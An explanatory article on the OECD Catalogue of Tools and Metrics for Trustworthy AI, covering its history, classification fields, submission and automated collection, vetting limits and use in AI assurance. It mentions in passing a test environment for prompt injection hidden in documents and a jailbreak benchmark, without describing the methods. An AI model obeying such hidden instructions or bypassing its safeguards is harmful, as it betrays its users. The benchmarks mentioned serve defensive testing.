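# The OECD Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI

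## Origins and purpose of the Catalogue

The OECD Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI (the Catalogue) is a free online directory of resources for building and checking artificial intelligence systems. It lists software, guidelines, technical standards, training courses and mathematical formulas. It is part of OECD.AI, the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Catalogue is still growing and had new entries on 12 November 2026, including a test environment for attacks that hide instructions in the documents an AI assistant reads.

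Outside organisations made most of the tools in the Catalogue, so how much a reader can learn about a tool from its listing depends on the OECD's purpose in listing it. That purpose goes back to choices a group of experts made in 2020 and 2021.

### The OECD and its AI Principles

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris, with 38 member governments in 2023. Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed its AI work in *Risky Analysis* for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. Dixon had sat on the expert group that drafted the OECD's AI principles. Industry, trade unions and civil society take part alongside governments in writing OECD standards. Kaye and Dixon class the OECD's AI standard as "soft law", meaning that it guides governments without binding them as a treaty would.

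Forty-two countries adopted that standard, the OECD AI Principles, in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed it a month later. It was the first AI standard agreed between governments. The framework paper from which the Catalogue descends, the OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021), sets out its five values-based principles:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should bring about outcomes that benefit people and the planet.
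- Human-centred values and fairness: AI systems should respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life, with safeguards that let people intervene.
- Transparency and explainability: those who build or run a system should give people enough information to understand its outcomes and challenge them.
- Robustness, security and safety: systems should function properly and traceably, and those responsible should manage the risks systematically.
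- Accountability: the people and organisations behind a system should answer for its proper working.

"Trustworthy" in the Catalogue's name means "respects these principles". The standard also contains five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and preparing for labour market changes.

The Principles set general goals. They state that a bank's AI system for scoring loan applicants should be fair, for example, but do not specify which of the many mathematical definitions of fairness to use or how to test for it. In early 2020 the OECD launched OECD.AI, which includes a database of national AI policies, alongside the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), which advises the organisation on policy, technical and business questions. Much of the network's early work concerned the gap between the Principles and practice.

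Testing the bank's system and reporting the result would be an example of AI assurance, which means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system meets stated requirements and communicating the answer. *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI* (Wyckoff, 2022) puts assurance last in a five-step routine for each stage of a system's life. An organisation defines which principles apply and whom the system affects, assesses the risks, mitigates them, monitors the results, and then provides assurance, which Wyckoff described as verifying (by audit or certification, for example) and communicating. For the bank, that might mean comparing approval rates across groups of applicants, having an auditor check the figures against an agreed limit, and publishing the finding. The Catalogue lists instruments for this kind of work rather than AI systems that have passed such checks.

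### The working group and its survey

A ONE AI working group on implementing trustworthy AI, which later OECD pages call the group on tools and accountability, was responsible for finding practical guidance. Its co-chairs were Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, Barry O'Brien of IBM and Adam Murray of the US State Department, who also chaired ONE AI. From May 2020 the group met online every three to four weeks.

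The group's membership list of March 2021 has more than ninety names, including OECD staff. Members came from governments as different as those of Denmark, Egypt, Japan and Singapore, from the German Trade Union Confederation, UNESCO and the standards bodies IEEE and ISO/IEC, and from Google, Facebook, DeepMind and OpenAI. Many of the organisations whose tools the group would later describe were therefore represented in it. This is hard to avoid if a group needs people who know the tools, but it matters for how the group could judge those tools.

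The members believed that plenty of tools already existed but that people could not find them. Information was sparse and scattered, and it rarely reached international policy discussions. The OECD's *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?* describes the group's plan for a shared space where people who build and run AI could exchange approaches, with the information in a common format so that others could compare it.

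The Catalogue began with a survey in June 2020 that asked organisations what they were doing to design, build and operate trustworthy AI. Each response had to describe something already implemented or being deployed, though not necessarily finished, and the respondent had to have been directly involved in the work or know it well. The survey received 75 submissions according to the framework paper, and "over 75" according to the group's own blog post.

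Private companies sent 51% of the submissions, groups that included several kinds of organisation 13%, the technical community 11%, the public sector 7% and others 18%. Respondents could select more than one principle. They selected transparency and explainability (61%) and human-centred values and fairness (60%) more often than inclusive growth and sustainable development (29%). These figures reflect who responded and what they chose to report, so they do not measure which tools existed or which ones worked.

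Each expert in the group then reviewed a random batch of six to eight submissions, rating their relevance to the Principles on a scale from "not so relevant" to "very relevant". The experts also noted strengths, weaknesses and gaps that recurred across their batch, and suggested opportunities for international co-operation. They could not review submissions from their own organisations. In total, they produced 254 reviews, an average of 3.4 per submission.

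The procedure was reasonably careful, but the reviewers kept reporting that the submissions were too different to compare. Some described something another organisation could use, such as a toolkit for detecting bias. Others described a particular application of AI, such as detecting fraud or disease, and a few did little more than draw attention to a report. There was no sensible way to rank a bias toolkit against a fraud detector, even though both can be relevant to fairness.

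So the group sorted the submissions into those three kinds and went forward with only the first. It defined a tool as an instrument or structured method that others can use to put the Principles into practice. That definition covers software libraries, checklists and training courses, but it excludes a company's account of its own AI product unless others could reuse the method. The original test for inclusion was therefore whether others could reuse a tool, and the group did not assess how well the tools worked.

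### The framework paper and its limit

The OECD published the result, *Tools for trustworthy AI* (2021), on 28 June 2021. The paper presents a scheme that sorts tools into technical, procedural and educational types and records information about each under seven headings, from where the tool came from to what resources it needs. The group revised the scheme through several rounds of expert testing and drew on related research from the Global Partnership on AI, the IEEE and Arizona State University.

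The paper applies the scheme to seven tools as examples. One is an educational game from the Danish government about dilemmas in data ethics, and another is a system for governing AI in the workplace, developed with a Norwegian trade union. Three came from the co-chairs' companies, counting LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Representatives of the organisations that created the tools filled in the details.

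According to the paper's executive summary, the framework was not designed to judge the quality or completeness of individual tools. The body of the paper repeats this point, once with the words "to date", suggesting that a later version might go further. The trouble with the survey suggests why the group stopped there. Experts who had struggled to compare 75 submissions were in no position to grade an open-ended collection, and a quality score would have required them to judge fellow members' products.

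The OECD was less modest in its summary of the paper, *From principles to practice*, where it said the framework helps practitioners determine which tool fits their case and "how well it supports the OECD AI Principles". The first claim is reasonable, since a description of a tool's users, scope and cost helps someone choose. The second is overstated, because although the framework has a field for relevance to each principle, in the worked examples the tool's own makers supplied the grade. They could give their tool a high mark for fairness because they considered it relevant to fairness, without anyone having shown that it makes AI systems fairer.

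The OECD now introduces the Catalogue by saying that tools are not always easy to find and that it is "even more difficult to know which ones are the most effective". A well-labelled directory makes tools easier to find, but judging their effectiveness requires evidence about results, which the framework was not built to collect.

### From paper to public website

The framework paper also set out a plan for a live, searchable database on OECD.AI, which the working group and the OECD's digital policy committee were to develop over 2021 and 2022. Organisations would submit their own tools, and the Secretariat, the OECD's staff, would vet the information for accuracy and neutrality. A regular review would keep entries current, and any that went two years in a row without a response or an update would be removed. The hope was for a virtuous cycle in which useful information would draw visitors,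 giving organisations a reason to keep their entries up to date.

The group wanted to add accounts of tools in use at a later stage, covering the resources each tool had needed, its strengths and weaknesses, and its risks. This part of the plan came closest to addressing the quality of the tools, which it left to users to judge.

Business at OECD, which represents companies in the OECD's work, made an early attempt at such accounts. *Implementing the OECD AI Principles* (Evgeniou and Boza, 2022) reports on structured interviews in which seven member companies (Amazon Web Services, AXA, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NEC and PwC) each discussed a tool or practice. The questions covered what the tool was, how it worked, who used it, an example of its use, and its challenges and limits.

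Some of the answers described limitations or changes of plan. AXA's Fairness Compass, a decision tree for choosing a suitable definition of fairness, worked only for classification problems, where a system sorts cases into categories. It did not help with the technical work of meeting the chosen definition. Meta had expected to use one method throughout to develop the feature that tells Facebook users why they are seeing a post or advertisement, but ended up using a different method for each application. Evgeniou and Boza concluded that organisations have to balance standard practice against adaptation to each case. For someone browsing a directory of tools, one company's success with a tool is therefore weak evidence that it will work at another.

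The evidence is limited to informed accounts from insiders, and nobody ran an independent test. The companies described their own work to a project run by their own representative body, and Evgeniou was a member of the ONE AI working group.

Evgeniou and Boza's report, dated 7 March 2022, refers to the OECD's database of tools in the present tense, but this was presumably a working version. Karine Perset, who worked on the project in the Secretariat, still listed the launch as an upcoming event on 6 December 2022, dated "December 2022 or January 2023 (TBC)" (Perset, 2022, *OECD & Trustworthy AI*). Kaye and Dixon date the launch to 2023, without giving a month. Both sources are consistent with a January 2023 launch, but the date in Perset's slides was provisional, so the evidence supports only the year.

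The project also changed between the paper and the website. The 2021 plan was for a database of tools. In March 2022 Wyckoff presented a "Catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI", and by that December Perset had a slide for a catalogue of "tools & metrics", made with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A metric is a measure, usually a formula, of a property of an AI system, such as fairness or robustness. The 2021 framework was not designed to describe metrics, but the OECD describes the Catalogue's classification of tools as "largely based" on it.

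## What the Catalogue contains and how entries are classified

The Catalogue has separate sections for tools, metrics and use cases, which are users' accounts of how a tool or metric worked in practice. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks, and the Implementation Chasms* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Catalogue listed 938 tools on 17 July 2025. Of these, 24 were trust marks, which are labels or certificates for AI systems or organisations that meet set criteria. The listing of a trust mark does not mean that the OECD has approved the systems that carry it.

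*Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), from the British research programme Responsible Ai UK, gives a slightly later count. Its main text gives the total as "over 1000" tools, but a footnote corrects this to 939 on 31 July 2025, after withdrawals at the Catalogue's latest biannual review. The total has probably changed since, because the OECD keeps adding tools. On 19 November 2026, the first 20 tools listed had all been uploaded on or after 12 October.

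### Three types of tool

Technical tools address a problem in an AI system through software, measurement or technical standards. For example, the AI Bias Auditing Tool, added to the Catalogue in November 2026, lets the user upload a table of data and choose a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and an outcome, such as loan approval. It then calculates each group's approval rate and the gap between them. The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, from an industry and academic consortium, measures how much known methods of bypassing a language model's safeguards reduce its safety.

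Procedural tools are guidance on how an organisation should carry out a task. One is a 13-point checklist for companies in Qatar that use AI with personal data, with the relevant legal article beside each point. Another, the CREST AI Charter, is closer to a voluntary pledge, under which cybersecurity organisations publicly support nine principles for using AI.

Educational tools build people's knowledge. Australia's GovAI platform has a training environment where civil servants practise with several AI models, and a Greek guide teaches the public to write instructions for AI systems. *Elements of AI*, a set of free online courses from Finland, was among the examples in the 2021 framework paper.

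The three types overlap. The OECD classed a Norwegian system for governing workplace AI as both procedural and educational in 2021, and it listed certification and lifecycle tools under both the technical and procedural categories. An entry can now have more than one type, and a risk management framework added in August 2026 has all three. GovAI has two entries, one educational and one technical. Of the 20 newest tools in the OECD's list in November 2026, 13 were technical and seven were procedural, and one of the technical tools was also educational.

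The definition of a tool has also become looser. In 2021, the working group required a tool to be an instrument or structured method that others could use. The OECD's current submission form, *Submit a tool to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, drops the words "structured" and "by others", and defines a tool as "an instrument, method or resource" that can help put the OECD AI Principles into practice. The FAQ page for the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* uses a still broader definition, "almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy".

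Some recent entries might not have passed the original test. In June 2026 the OECD listed Amazon Nova Premier, a general-purpose AI model that Amazon had evaluated under its own safety framework, and FlowMS, which analyses meter readings to save water in Amazon's buildings. FlowMS is an application of AI, much like the fraud detectors that the working group had excluded in 2020. Readers therefore have to read an entry's description to find out whether it is a tool for building or checking trustworthy AI.

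### The seven dimensions

The 2021 framework has 25 fields in seven groups, called dimensions. Most fields have a fixed list of options so that visitors can compare tools.

| Dimension | Fields | Question for someone choosing a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Name; link; short summary | What is it, and where is the full version? |
| Origin | Developing organisation; its stakeholder group, such as academia or the private sector; country; date of first publication; contact email (not public) | Who made it, and how old is it? |
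| Categorisation | Type of approach; type of tool, from 18 named categories such as guidelines or technical standards | Is it software, a process or training? |
| Scope | Technology platform; target stakeholder group; policy area; geographical scope; target users; people affected; lifecycle stages | Does it suit our sector, staff and stage of work? |
| Alignment with principles | A grade for relevance to each international AI principle | Which aims does it serve? |
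| Adoption potential | Maturity; how its makers keep it up to date; conditions of use; resources needed; who has to take part | Can we afford it and run it? |
| Implementation incentives | Expected benefits; enforcement mechanisms | What would we gain, and would anyone hold us to it? |

A bank that wants to check its loan-scoring system could use these fields to narrow its search. The lifecycle stage field, for instance, has six options, from planning and design to operation and monitoring, plus one for "all stages". If the bank has already built its system, it can skip tools for collecting training data and look under verification and validation. It could then use the resources field to see whether a tool needs specialist knowledge, data or money.

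None of the 25 fields is for test results or an independent evaluation. The maturity field comes closest to recording performance, with options that include "project stage", "running code" and "implemented in multiple projects". Use in several projects suggests that a tool is practical, but does not show that it made those projects' AI systems fairer or safer. The benefits field records only what a tool's makers expect. In the paper's seven worked examples, every tool had at least two expected benefits, most often a lower risk of system failure. The OECD called the resource estimates in these examples "subjective assessments" from the submitting organisations.

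The live site keeps most of this structure but arranges it differently. The OECD's form starts with the name, descriptions and links, followed by groups of fields for type, usage rights and objectives, origin, scope, adoptability, implementation incentives and keywords. The short description is limited to 80 words. The submitter must supply at least one link, which can be to a website, a chat workspace or a page on a code-sharing site such as GitHub. They must also state their relation to the tool, which is useful because a maker and a customer may describe the same tool differently. The 2021 list of fields had no equivalent question.

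The larger change is that the form no longer has a separate heading for alignment with the OECD AI Principles. Entries instead have objectives, which are labels for the aspect of trustworthy AI that a tool serves. Objectives are narrower than the principles; transparency and explainability, for example, form one principle but two objectives. However, an objective either applies to a tool or does not, whereas under the 2021 framework a tool's maker could grade how relevant the tool was to each principle. ChatGPT assigns some of the labels for software that the OECD collects automatically.

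Labels are also incomplete, at least in the list that visitors browse. Of the 20 newest tools in November 2026, all had a type and 16 had a country, but only five had a lifecycle stage and three had an objective. EduFair-Bench had no objective listed, although its purpose is to test fairness, specifically whether AI tutors teach some groups of students worse than others. A visitor who relied on these labels could miss it.

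### One entry from top to bottom

The AI and data protection risk toolkit is a good example of a full entry. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, made it for organisations whose AI systems process personal data.

The OECD's page, *AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit*, opens with a six-paragraph description in the ICO's own voice. The toolkit lists risks to people's rights and practical steps to reduce those risks. It arranges these by stage of development, and users can also filter them by type of risk, such as collecting more data than necessary. Users score each risk as high, medium, low or non-applicable in their own setting. Using the toolkit is voluntary. It can complement the data protection impact assessment that the law requires for high-risk processing, but it does not replace one, and it may not cover every risk. A small company could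 tell from this description within a few minutes whether the toolkit was worth opening.

The page then has a panel headed "About the tool", with fields for the developing organisation, country of origin, type of approach, target users, stakeholder group and technology platforms. Fourteen tags follow, including "ai auditing", "legal playbook", and both "evaluate" and "evaluation". The use cases section contained only an invitation to submit one. The page ends with a disclaimer that the OECD does not endorse the tools in the Catalogue.

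The panel omits several of the framework's fields, including maturity, resources needed, how the ICO keeps the toolkit up to date, and lifecycle stage, even though the toolkit follows the lifecycle, according to its description. The page also has no version number or date. Charlotte Halford (2022), in *The ICO launches an AI and data protection risk toolkit*, reported that version 1.0 came out in May 2022, after two trial versions in 2021. The ICO's own page, *AI and data protection risk toolkit*, offers the toolkit as a spreadsheet and has a notice that new data protection provisions are now in force in the UK. The Catalogue entry does not mention this change in the law.

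The entry also includes no information on how many organisations have used the toolkit, whether two assessors would give the same risk the same score, or whether users found problems they would otherwise have missed. Such information would belong in the use-case section. According to the description, following the suggested steps makes compliance with the law "more likely", which is plausible because the regulator wrote them. The ICO separately asked users for case studies, but it is no longer seeking them.

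### Use cases

Other tools do have use cases, though some are more informative than others. The OECD's list of tool use cases in April 2026 included one in which a software developer used Google's What-If Tool to find errors in a health care model. In another, FairLens, a tool for detecting bias, found racial bias in the data behind an algorithm for predicting whether convicted criminals would reoffend. Both give a prospective user a concrete example of the tool finding a problem in a particular system.

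Other cases are weaker as evidence. The Fairness Compass case, about the AXA decision tree that Evgeniou and Boza described, is a sample scenario in human resources. IBM wrote the examples for its own Factsheets, a method of documenting AI models. The entry for Shakers, a company that matches freelancers to projects, describes the company's AI system and what it does for clients. Even the better cases are biased, since people who abandon a tool have little reason to write about it.

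### Metrics

The metrics section is smaller than the tools section. The OECD gives no total on its metrics page, but the fifth page of the list had 20 metrics in November 2025, so there were at least 100 if the first four pages were equally full. The metrics range from general statistics, such as the Hellinger distance between two probability distributions, to specialised scores for judging a summary of text and images. Methods for explaining a model's decisions, such as SHAP and LIME, also count as metrics.

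A metric entry has a description, often with a formula, and may have fields for objectives, lifecycle stages, target users and stages of risk management. Some entries are informative without a formula. The OECD's entry for demographic disparity uses the example of college admissions, where there is a disparity if women make up 46% of rejected applicants but only 32% of accepted ones. The entry for equal performance, which concerns whether a medical model is equally accurate for different groups of patients, explains which of three versions suits which clinical situation. It is also more open about drawbacks than most tool descriptions, warning that forcing a model to meet one of the versions can cause more false alarms.

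The links from metrics to use cases are much less reliable. The entry for equal performance lists 28 "related use cases", but they come from only nine pieces of research, several of which appear four or five times. One is a health care study on medical device approvals, but most of the others deal with subjects such as forecasting company earnings or dividing images into regions. The number of use cases listed under a metric is therefore a poor measure of how widely people use it.

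The OECD also defines metrics inconsistently across its own pages. On the FAQ page and the form *Submit a use case about a metric*, it describes metrics as "often represented through mathematical formulas". But on the form for new metrics, *Submit a metric to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it describes a metric as a way of applying a tool to a particular problem, such as preventing fraud, and requires the submitter to provide "an overview of the use case". This wording describes a use case and seems to have been copied from another form. A contributor who followed it literally would submit an account of an application instead of a measure.

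Word error rate (WER) is one of the entries that does have a formula. It measures how often speech recognition software gets words wrong, and the OECD's entry defines it as:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions, where the software replaced a spoken word with a different one. D is the number of deletions, or spoken words it left out, and I is the number of insertions, or words it added. N is the number of words the person spoke, which equals S + D + C, where C is the number of words the software got right. Because the transcript may be longer or shorter than the original, a program first aligns the two in the way that needs the fewest changes to turn one into the other.

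Suppose a bank tests its telephone system on two callers, who each say the same two sentences.

| Caller | Spoken | Recognised | S | D | I | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | please cancel my card today | please cancel my card today | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A | what is my balance | what is the balance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | please cancel my card today | please counsel my car | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | what is my balance | what is in my balance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

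Altogether there are three substitutions, one deletion and one insertion in 18 spoken words, so the WER is 5/18, or about 28%. The WER is 1/9 (about 11%) for caller A and 4/9 (about 44%) for caller B. If the same gap appeared across many callers with B's accent, the bank would have a fairness problem that it could not see from the overall WER.

In the entry for word error rate (WER), a paragraph on the metric's relevance to trustworthy AI recommends comparing rates across languages and groups of speakers. The paragraph links WER to robustness and transparency but not to fairness, and it explains only the link to robustness. Two of the entry's three related use cases concern speech recognition, and the third concerns an image-processing model.

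The formula also treats all errors alike. Transcribing "my" as "the" counts as much as transcribing "cancel" as "counsel", although only the second is likely to send a customer to the wrong department. The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on insertions. If a caller says "yes" and the software transcribes "yes it is", the WER is 200%. The entry sets no acceptable level, so the bank would have to choose its own and decide which groups of callers to compare.

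## How entries are added, checked and used for AI assurance

Entries in the Catalogue come from people who submit them, software that collects them from public websites, and partner organisations. Human checking probably varies between these sources, but the list that visitors browse does not show how each tool was added.

### Submission by makers and others

Anyone can submit a tool, metric or use case, even one they had no part in making. The OECD tells visitors that the Catalogue "can only exist with your contributions". The submitter of a tool writes a short description and a longer account of its background and objectives. The Secretariat reviews the submission before publishing it.

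The OECD's *Global Call for AI in Government* (2026) includes a form for public-sector tools that has nearly the same headings as the Catalogue's form and shows every answer option. It lists 21 named types of tool and 11 objectives, and a submitter can choose at most three of each. A limit of three objectives would make it hard to describe TrustLLM fully, a toolkit in the Catalogue that tests language models for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics.

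Objectives, lifecycle stages and benefits are optional on the government form. If they are also optional on the Catalogue's main form, that would help explain why so few recent entries have an objective. Submitters can choose from seven expected benefits, such as faster implementation, but there is no equivalent list of drawbacks. The best place for evidence is the long description, where the OECD requests details of results and impacts "to the extent possible".

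The OECD gives stricter instructions for use cases. Contributors have up to 1,000 words to describe the benefits and problems they experienced, and must avoid promotional language. The OECD also asks whether they tried other tools for the same purpose and how those compared. A frank answer would tell a bank choosing between two bias toolkits more than either maker's description.

The OECD also sought submissions in 2026. Through its *Global call for ‘Governing with Artificial Intelligence’*, which closed on 20 March, it promised to feature "top tools" for government in the Catalogue. Companies and universities could take part if the public sector was closely involved in the work or public servants were key users. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, the OECD launched a separate call for open-source tools with partners including Mozilla, Mistral AI and the UK AI Security Institute. Ministers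 and delegates then named this expansion of the Catalogue among their key projects in a Global Partnership on AI statement, the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). The words "top" and "selected" in the two calls suggest a competition, but neither announcement gives selection criteria.

Organisations gained another way to contribute tools to the Catalogue on 28 May 2026, when the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. Under this voluntary scheme, which grew out of a G7 initiative, organisations report what they do to make AI trustworthy. They can now also refer to tools in the Catalogue in their reports. Amazon and Salesforce were among more than 50 organisations that had pledged to file a report, and tools from both companies appeared in the OECD's list on 3 June.

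The timing suggests but does not prove that these tools came through the new link. If they did, that might explain why the catalogue includes FlowMS, Amazon's water-saving software, since a company reporting on its responsible use of AI may well include its own applications.

### Automatic collection

Software finds many of the technical tools without anyone submitting them. The OECD's FAQ describes a process with roughly these steps:

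1. A program retrieves AI-related projects, called repositories, from GitHub.
2. It keeps only the popular ones, measured by stars, which are users' bookmarks, and forks, which are copies that other developers make to work on.
3. ChatGPT fills in labels such as the relevant AI principle, purpose, lifecycle stage and target users.
4. A review of the labels follows, "to ensure data quality".

The FAQ gives two different cut-offs for popularity: the 99th percentile for stars and forks in its description of technical tools, and the 90th percentile "for each AI principle" in its section on automated submission. For example, if the program found 10,000 repositories, 400 of them about fairness, a 99th-percentile cut-off across the whole set would admit about 100 projects, possibly none of them about fairness. A 90th-percentile cut-off within each principle would admit about 40 fairness projects,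 even if they were obscure compared with the rest.

One figure may be left over from an earlier version of the process, but the OECD does not say which is current. It also does not explain how it combines stars with forks, or how it sorts projects by principle before ranking them if ChatGPT assigns the principle afterwards.

Under either rule, popularity is a weak guide to quality. Stars and forks show that developers noticed a project and perhaps found it useful, but not that a bias detector finds the biases it should. A project can also keep its stars long after its makers stop maintaining it. A new tool for a narrow problem might work well but never reach the cut-off, so someone would have to submit it. The FAQ says that most technical tools in the Catalogue are popular GitHub projects, so many of their makers probably never applied for a listing.

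For metrics, the OECD used Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their code and results. It retrieved AI-related papers, identified the metrics and use cases in them, and published these in the Catalogue. ChatGPT assigned some of the labels, such as the relevant principle and the target sector. The FAQ mentions a later review of ChatGPT's labels for GitHub tools but not for metrics. Automatic matching may explain why the entry for equal performance in medicine has "related use cases" about company earnings.

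That source, Papers with Code, shut down in July 2025, although its data remains public, according to Coursera. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* reports that Meta, its owner, closed it on 24 or 25 July. CodeSOTA's *The Papers with Code API, and what replaced it* (2026) adds that the API, which let other programs fetch the site's data, stopped responding that month and has no direct successor. CodeSOTA has an interest in the matter because it offers a replacement service, but an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who signs as Niels also described the old site as no longer maintained and said he was working to revive it.

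The OECD's FAQ still describes the Papers with Code process in the present tense. The OECD could be using the archived data or a replacement that it has not announced. If it is using neither, new metrics are now added only when people submit them. The archive would be of little help with metrics invented after July 2025, including many for AI agents, so a metric may be missing from the catalogue because it is too new.

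### Partner organisations

The AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads with Britain's national standards and measurement bodies, supplies the catalogue with published standards specifically about AI. Khullar, in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*, explains that the Hub will add new standards as they appear, but leaves out drafts and standards on related subjects such as cybersecurity, data and software engineering. A company preparing for a future standard, or securing the computers that run its AI, would therefore also need the Hub's own database.

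The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) contributes case studies to the catalogue. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, which the government launched in June 2023, collects examples of organisations checking AI systems in practice. The OECD calls the British contributions "vetted use cases" but does not explain the vetting. DSIT states that including a case study does not mean the government endorses the technique or the organisation. The case studies are useful as examples, but appearing in a second government-backed collection does not make them stronger evidence.

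Business at OECD also contributed the results of its 2022 project to the OECD's database, according to Evgeniou and Boza. The OECD names the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first among the partners, but NIST's role is harder to establish because its Catalogue page has only the standard introduction and disclaimer. The other partners include the European Commission, the non-profit Partnership on AI and a research institute at the University of Tokyo, also without details of what each supplied. The OECD separately thanks a group from Duke University for its contributions.

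### Keeping entries current

The OECD holds a "biannual" review, in which it encourages organisations to submit new tools and update existing entries. It is unclear from the FAQ whether "biannual" means twice a year, as it usually does, or every two years. Business, civil society and trade union bodies that advise the OECD help with the review. The OECD has kept the 2021 plan's rule of removing entries after two years without an update.

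Responsible AI UK reported withdrawals at a review in 2025, which is some evidence that removals happen. If both its original and corrected counts are right, the total fell by more than 60. The two-year rule could explain these withdrawals, but so could makers asking the OECD to remove their tools, and the count does not distinguish between the two.

Individual entries are hard to check against the rule. The OECD's *NIST Trustworthy & Responsible Artificial Intelligence Resource Center (AIRC)*, an entry still online in June 2026, reads like a launch notice and says the centre "will grow with enhancements". The page has a link for modifying the entry but no date of last update, so readers can't tell whether NIST confirmed the old text recently or nobody has looked at it for years.

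The upload dates in the list are no substitute. TrustLLM was presented at a conference in 2024, but the OECD added it only in October 2026. It is also unclear how the rule applies to projects collected automatically from GitHub, since their makers may not know they have an entry to update.

### What the Secretariat checks

The OECD's FAQ page seems to contradict itself about whether the OECD vets submissions. The section on how the Catalogue is compiled says that the Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but the disclaimer at the foot of the page says that the tools and metrics "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". On its submission form, the OECD also promises to vet each submission before publication.

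The simplest way to reconcile these statements is to assume that the Secretariat checks a tool's description but not the tool itself. The OECD does not put it this way, but this interpretation fits the wording, since the promise concerns submissions and the disclaimer concerns tools. It also fits the 2021 plan, under which the Secretariat was to vet the information organisations sent in.

The OECD says on a separate disclosures page that it asks contributors to verify their own contributions, and that it and its partners "do not independently verify" the accuracy, completeness or validity of third-party information. It warns readers to expect errors and omissions. A description can therefore pass the Secretariat's review and still be wrong. The Secretariat presumably reads submissions for relevance, clarity and tone, and may correct obvious mistakes, without checking the claims against outside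 evidence.

Recent entries suggest that the review affects their tone. Most descriptions in the OECD's list from November 2026 have the same plain style, and several mention limitations that marketing copy might omit. The entry for xsoft comply, a Korean record-keeping product, says that it is at an early stage and "does not certify compliance". Another entry says that OWASP, a security organisation, has not endorsed an unofficial checklist based on its work.

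Some entries from June were closer to advertising, such as one for a service that "exposes hidden safety and security threats". The most likely explanation for the change is that the Secretariat now edits descriptions more heavily or gives contributors closer instructions. A few promotional phrases still remain, and a modest description is not evidence that a tool works.

The AI Bias Auditing Tool compares approval rates between groups. A reviewer could read its description, open the link and remove any exaggerated language in a few minutes. To find out whether the tool calculates the gap between groups correctly, the reviewer would have to run it on data with a known answer. Nothing in the OECD's account of its process suggests that anyone runs such a test, and the World Privacy Forum has called for stronger gatekeeping.

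### Finding assurance tools

A directory with light checks can still be useful. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose successor now runs DSIT's portfolio, found that companies willing to have their AI systems checked often did not know which techniques existed or how to apply them. DSIT calls the Catalogue a "one-stop-shop" and refers readers of its portfolio there for tools and metrics. The portfolio is meant for people who design, develop, deploy or buy AI systems, who could also use the Catalogue.

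A developer at a bank might search the catalogue for code that compares loan approvals across groups, while a compliance officer might want a risk checklist or a published standard. A manager buying a system from outside could look for an audit firm. Each would then have to examine the tool at its source and try it on their own case, because AI assurance requires a result for a particular system.

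Certification requires much more than a listing. Under DSIT's definition, an independent body attests that a product, service, organisation or person has been tested against objective standards and met them. The OECD does no such testing for the Catalogue and sets no pass mark for performance. A certificate would also cover the bank's loan-scoring system itself, whereas a listing covers only the tool used to check it.

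The Catalogue also lists certification schemes and ratings, and readers can easily mistake their judgements for the OECD's. TrustedMCP, for example, makes its own judgement of the connectors that AI agents use to reach outside tools and data, giving each a grade from A to D based on four security checks.

Official bodies nevertheless direct people to the Catalogue. AI Singapore's *Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a page for learners, recommends it and says that such a catalogue provides a framework for evaluating how trustworthy AI systems are. This overstates what the Catalogue offers, since its classification describes tools and contains no method for judging a system.

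The OECD (2026) gives the Catalogue a limited role in the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which two of its committees approved in January. This voluntary guidance sets out six steps, from setting policies to remedying harm, for companies to find and deal with the harm that their AI activities might cause. The OECD suggests that companies read the core framework before turning to more specific resources, including modules on the Catalogue. Under the step on policies and management systems, it also gives the Catalogue as an example of a collaborative initiative that companies could join to develop and share good practice. The OECD does not say in either place that using a listed tool proves a company has dealt with a risk.

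The OECD planned a separate online tool for mid-2026, according to *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* from AusNCP, the Australian office that promotes the OECD's standards for business. The tool was meant to help companies understand AI risk and compare national frameworks with the OECD's due diligence guidance.

Companies that sell assurance have been less careful about what a listing means. Holistic AI announced that the OECD had "accepted" its governance platform, two kinds of audit, a set of guides to reducing risk and an open-source software library, and called them "the approved tools". In a later press release, Holistic AI (2024) used the more neutral word "included". Lumenova AI's *A Proud Addition to the OECD.AI Database* (2023) calls the listing of its risk management platform a "recognition" of the company's commitment to responsible AI.

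*BABL AI Added to OECD.AI Database* (Werner, 2024) announced the listing of BABL AI, an audit firm. In a February 2026 update to the page, the firm said it was still listed and linked this visibility to demand for "trusted, third-party AI assurance providers".

"Accepted" is fair if it means that the Secretariat agreed to publish a submission, but "approved" and "recognition" imply a judgement of merit, which the OECD expressly disclaims. The difference matters most when the product is itself a form of assurance. Holistic AI, for example, describes one of its listed audits as "fully independent and impartial" and says it ensures compliance with New York City's bias audit rules. An employer that needed such an audit would have to check the auditor's independence and methods against those rules, and the OECD does not claim to have checked either.

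## Assessments of its coverage and quality

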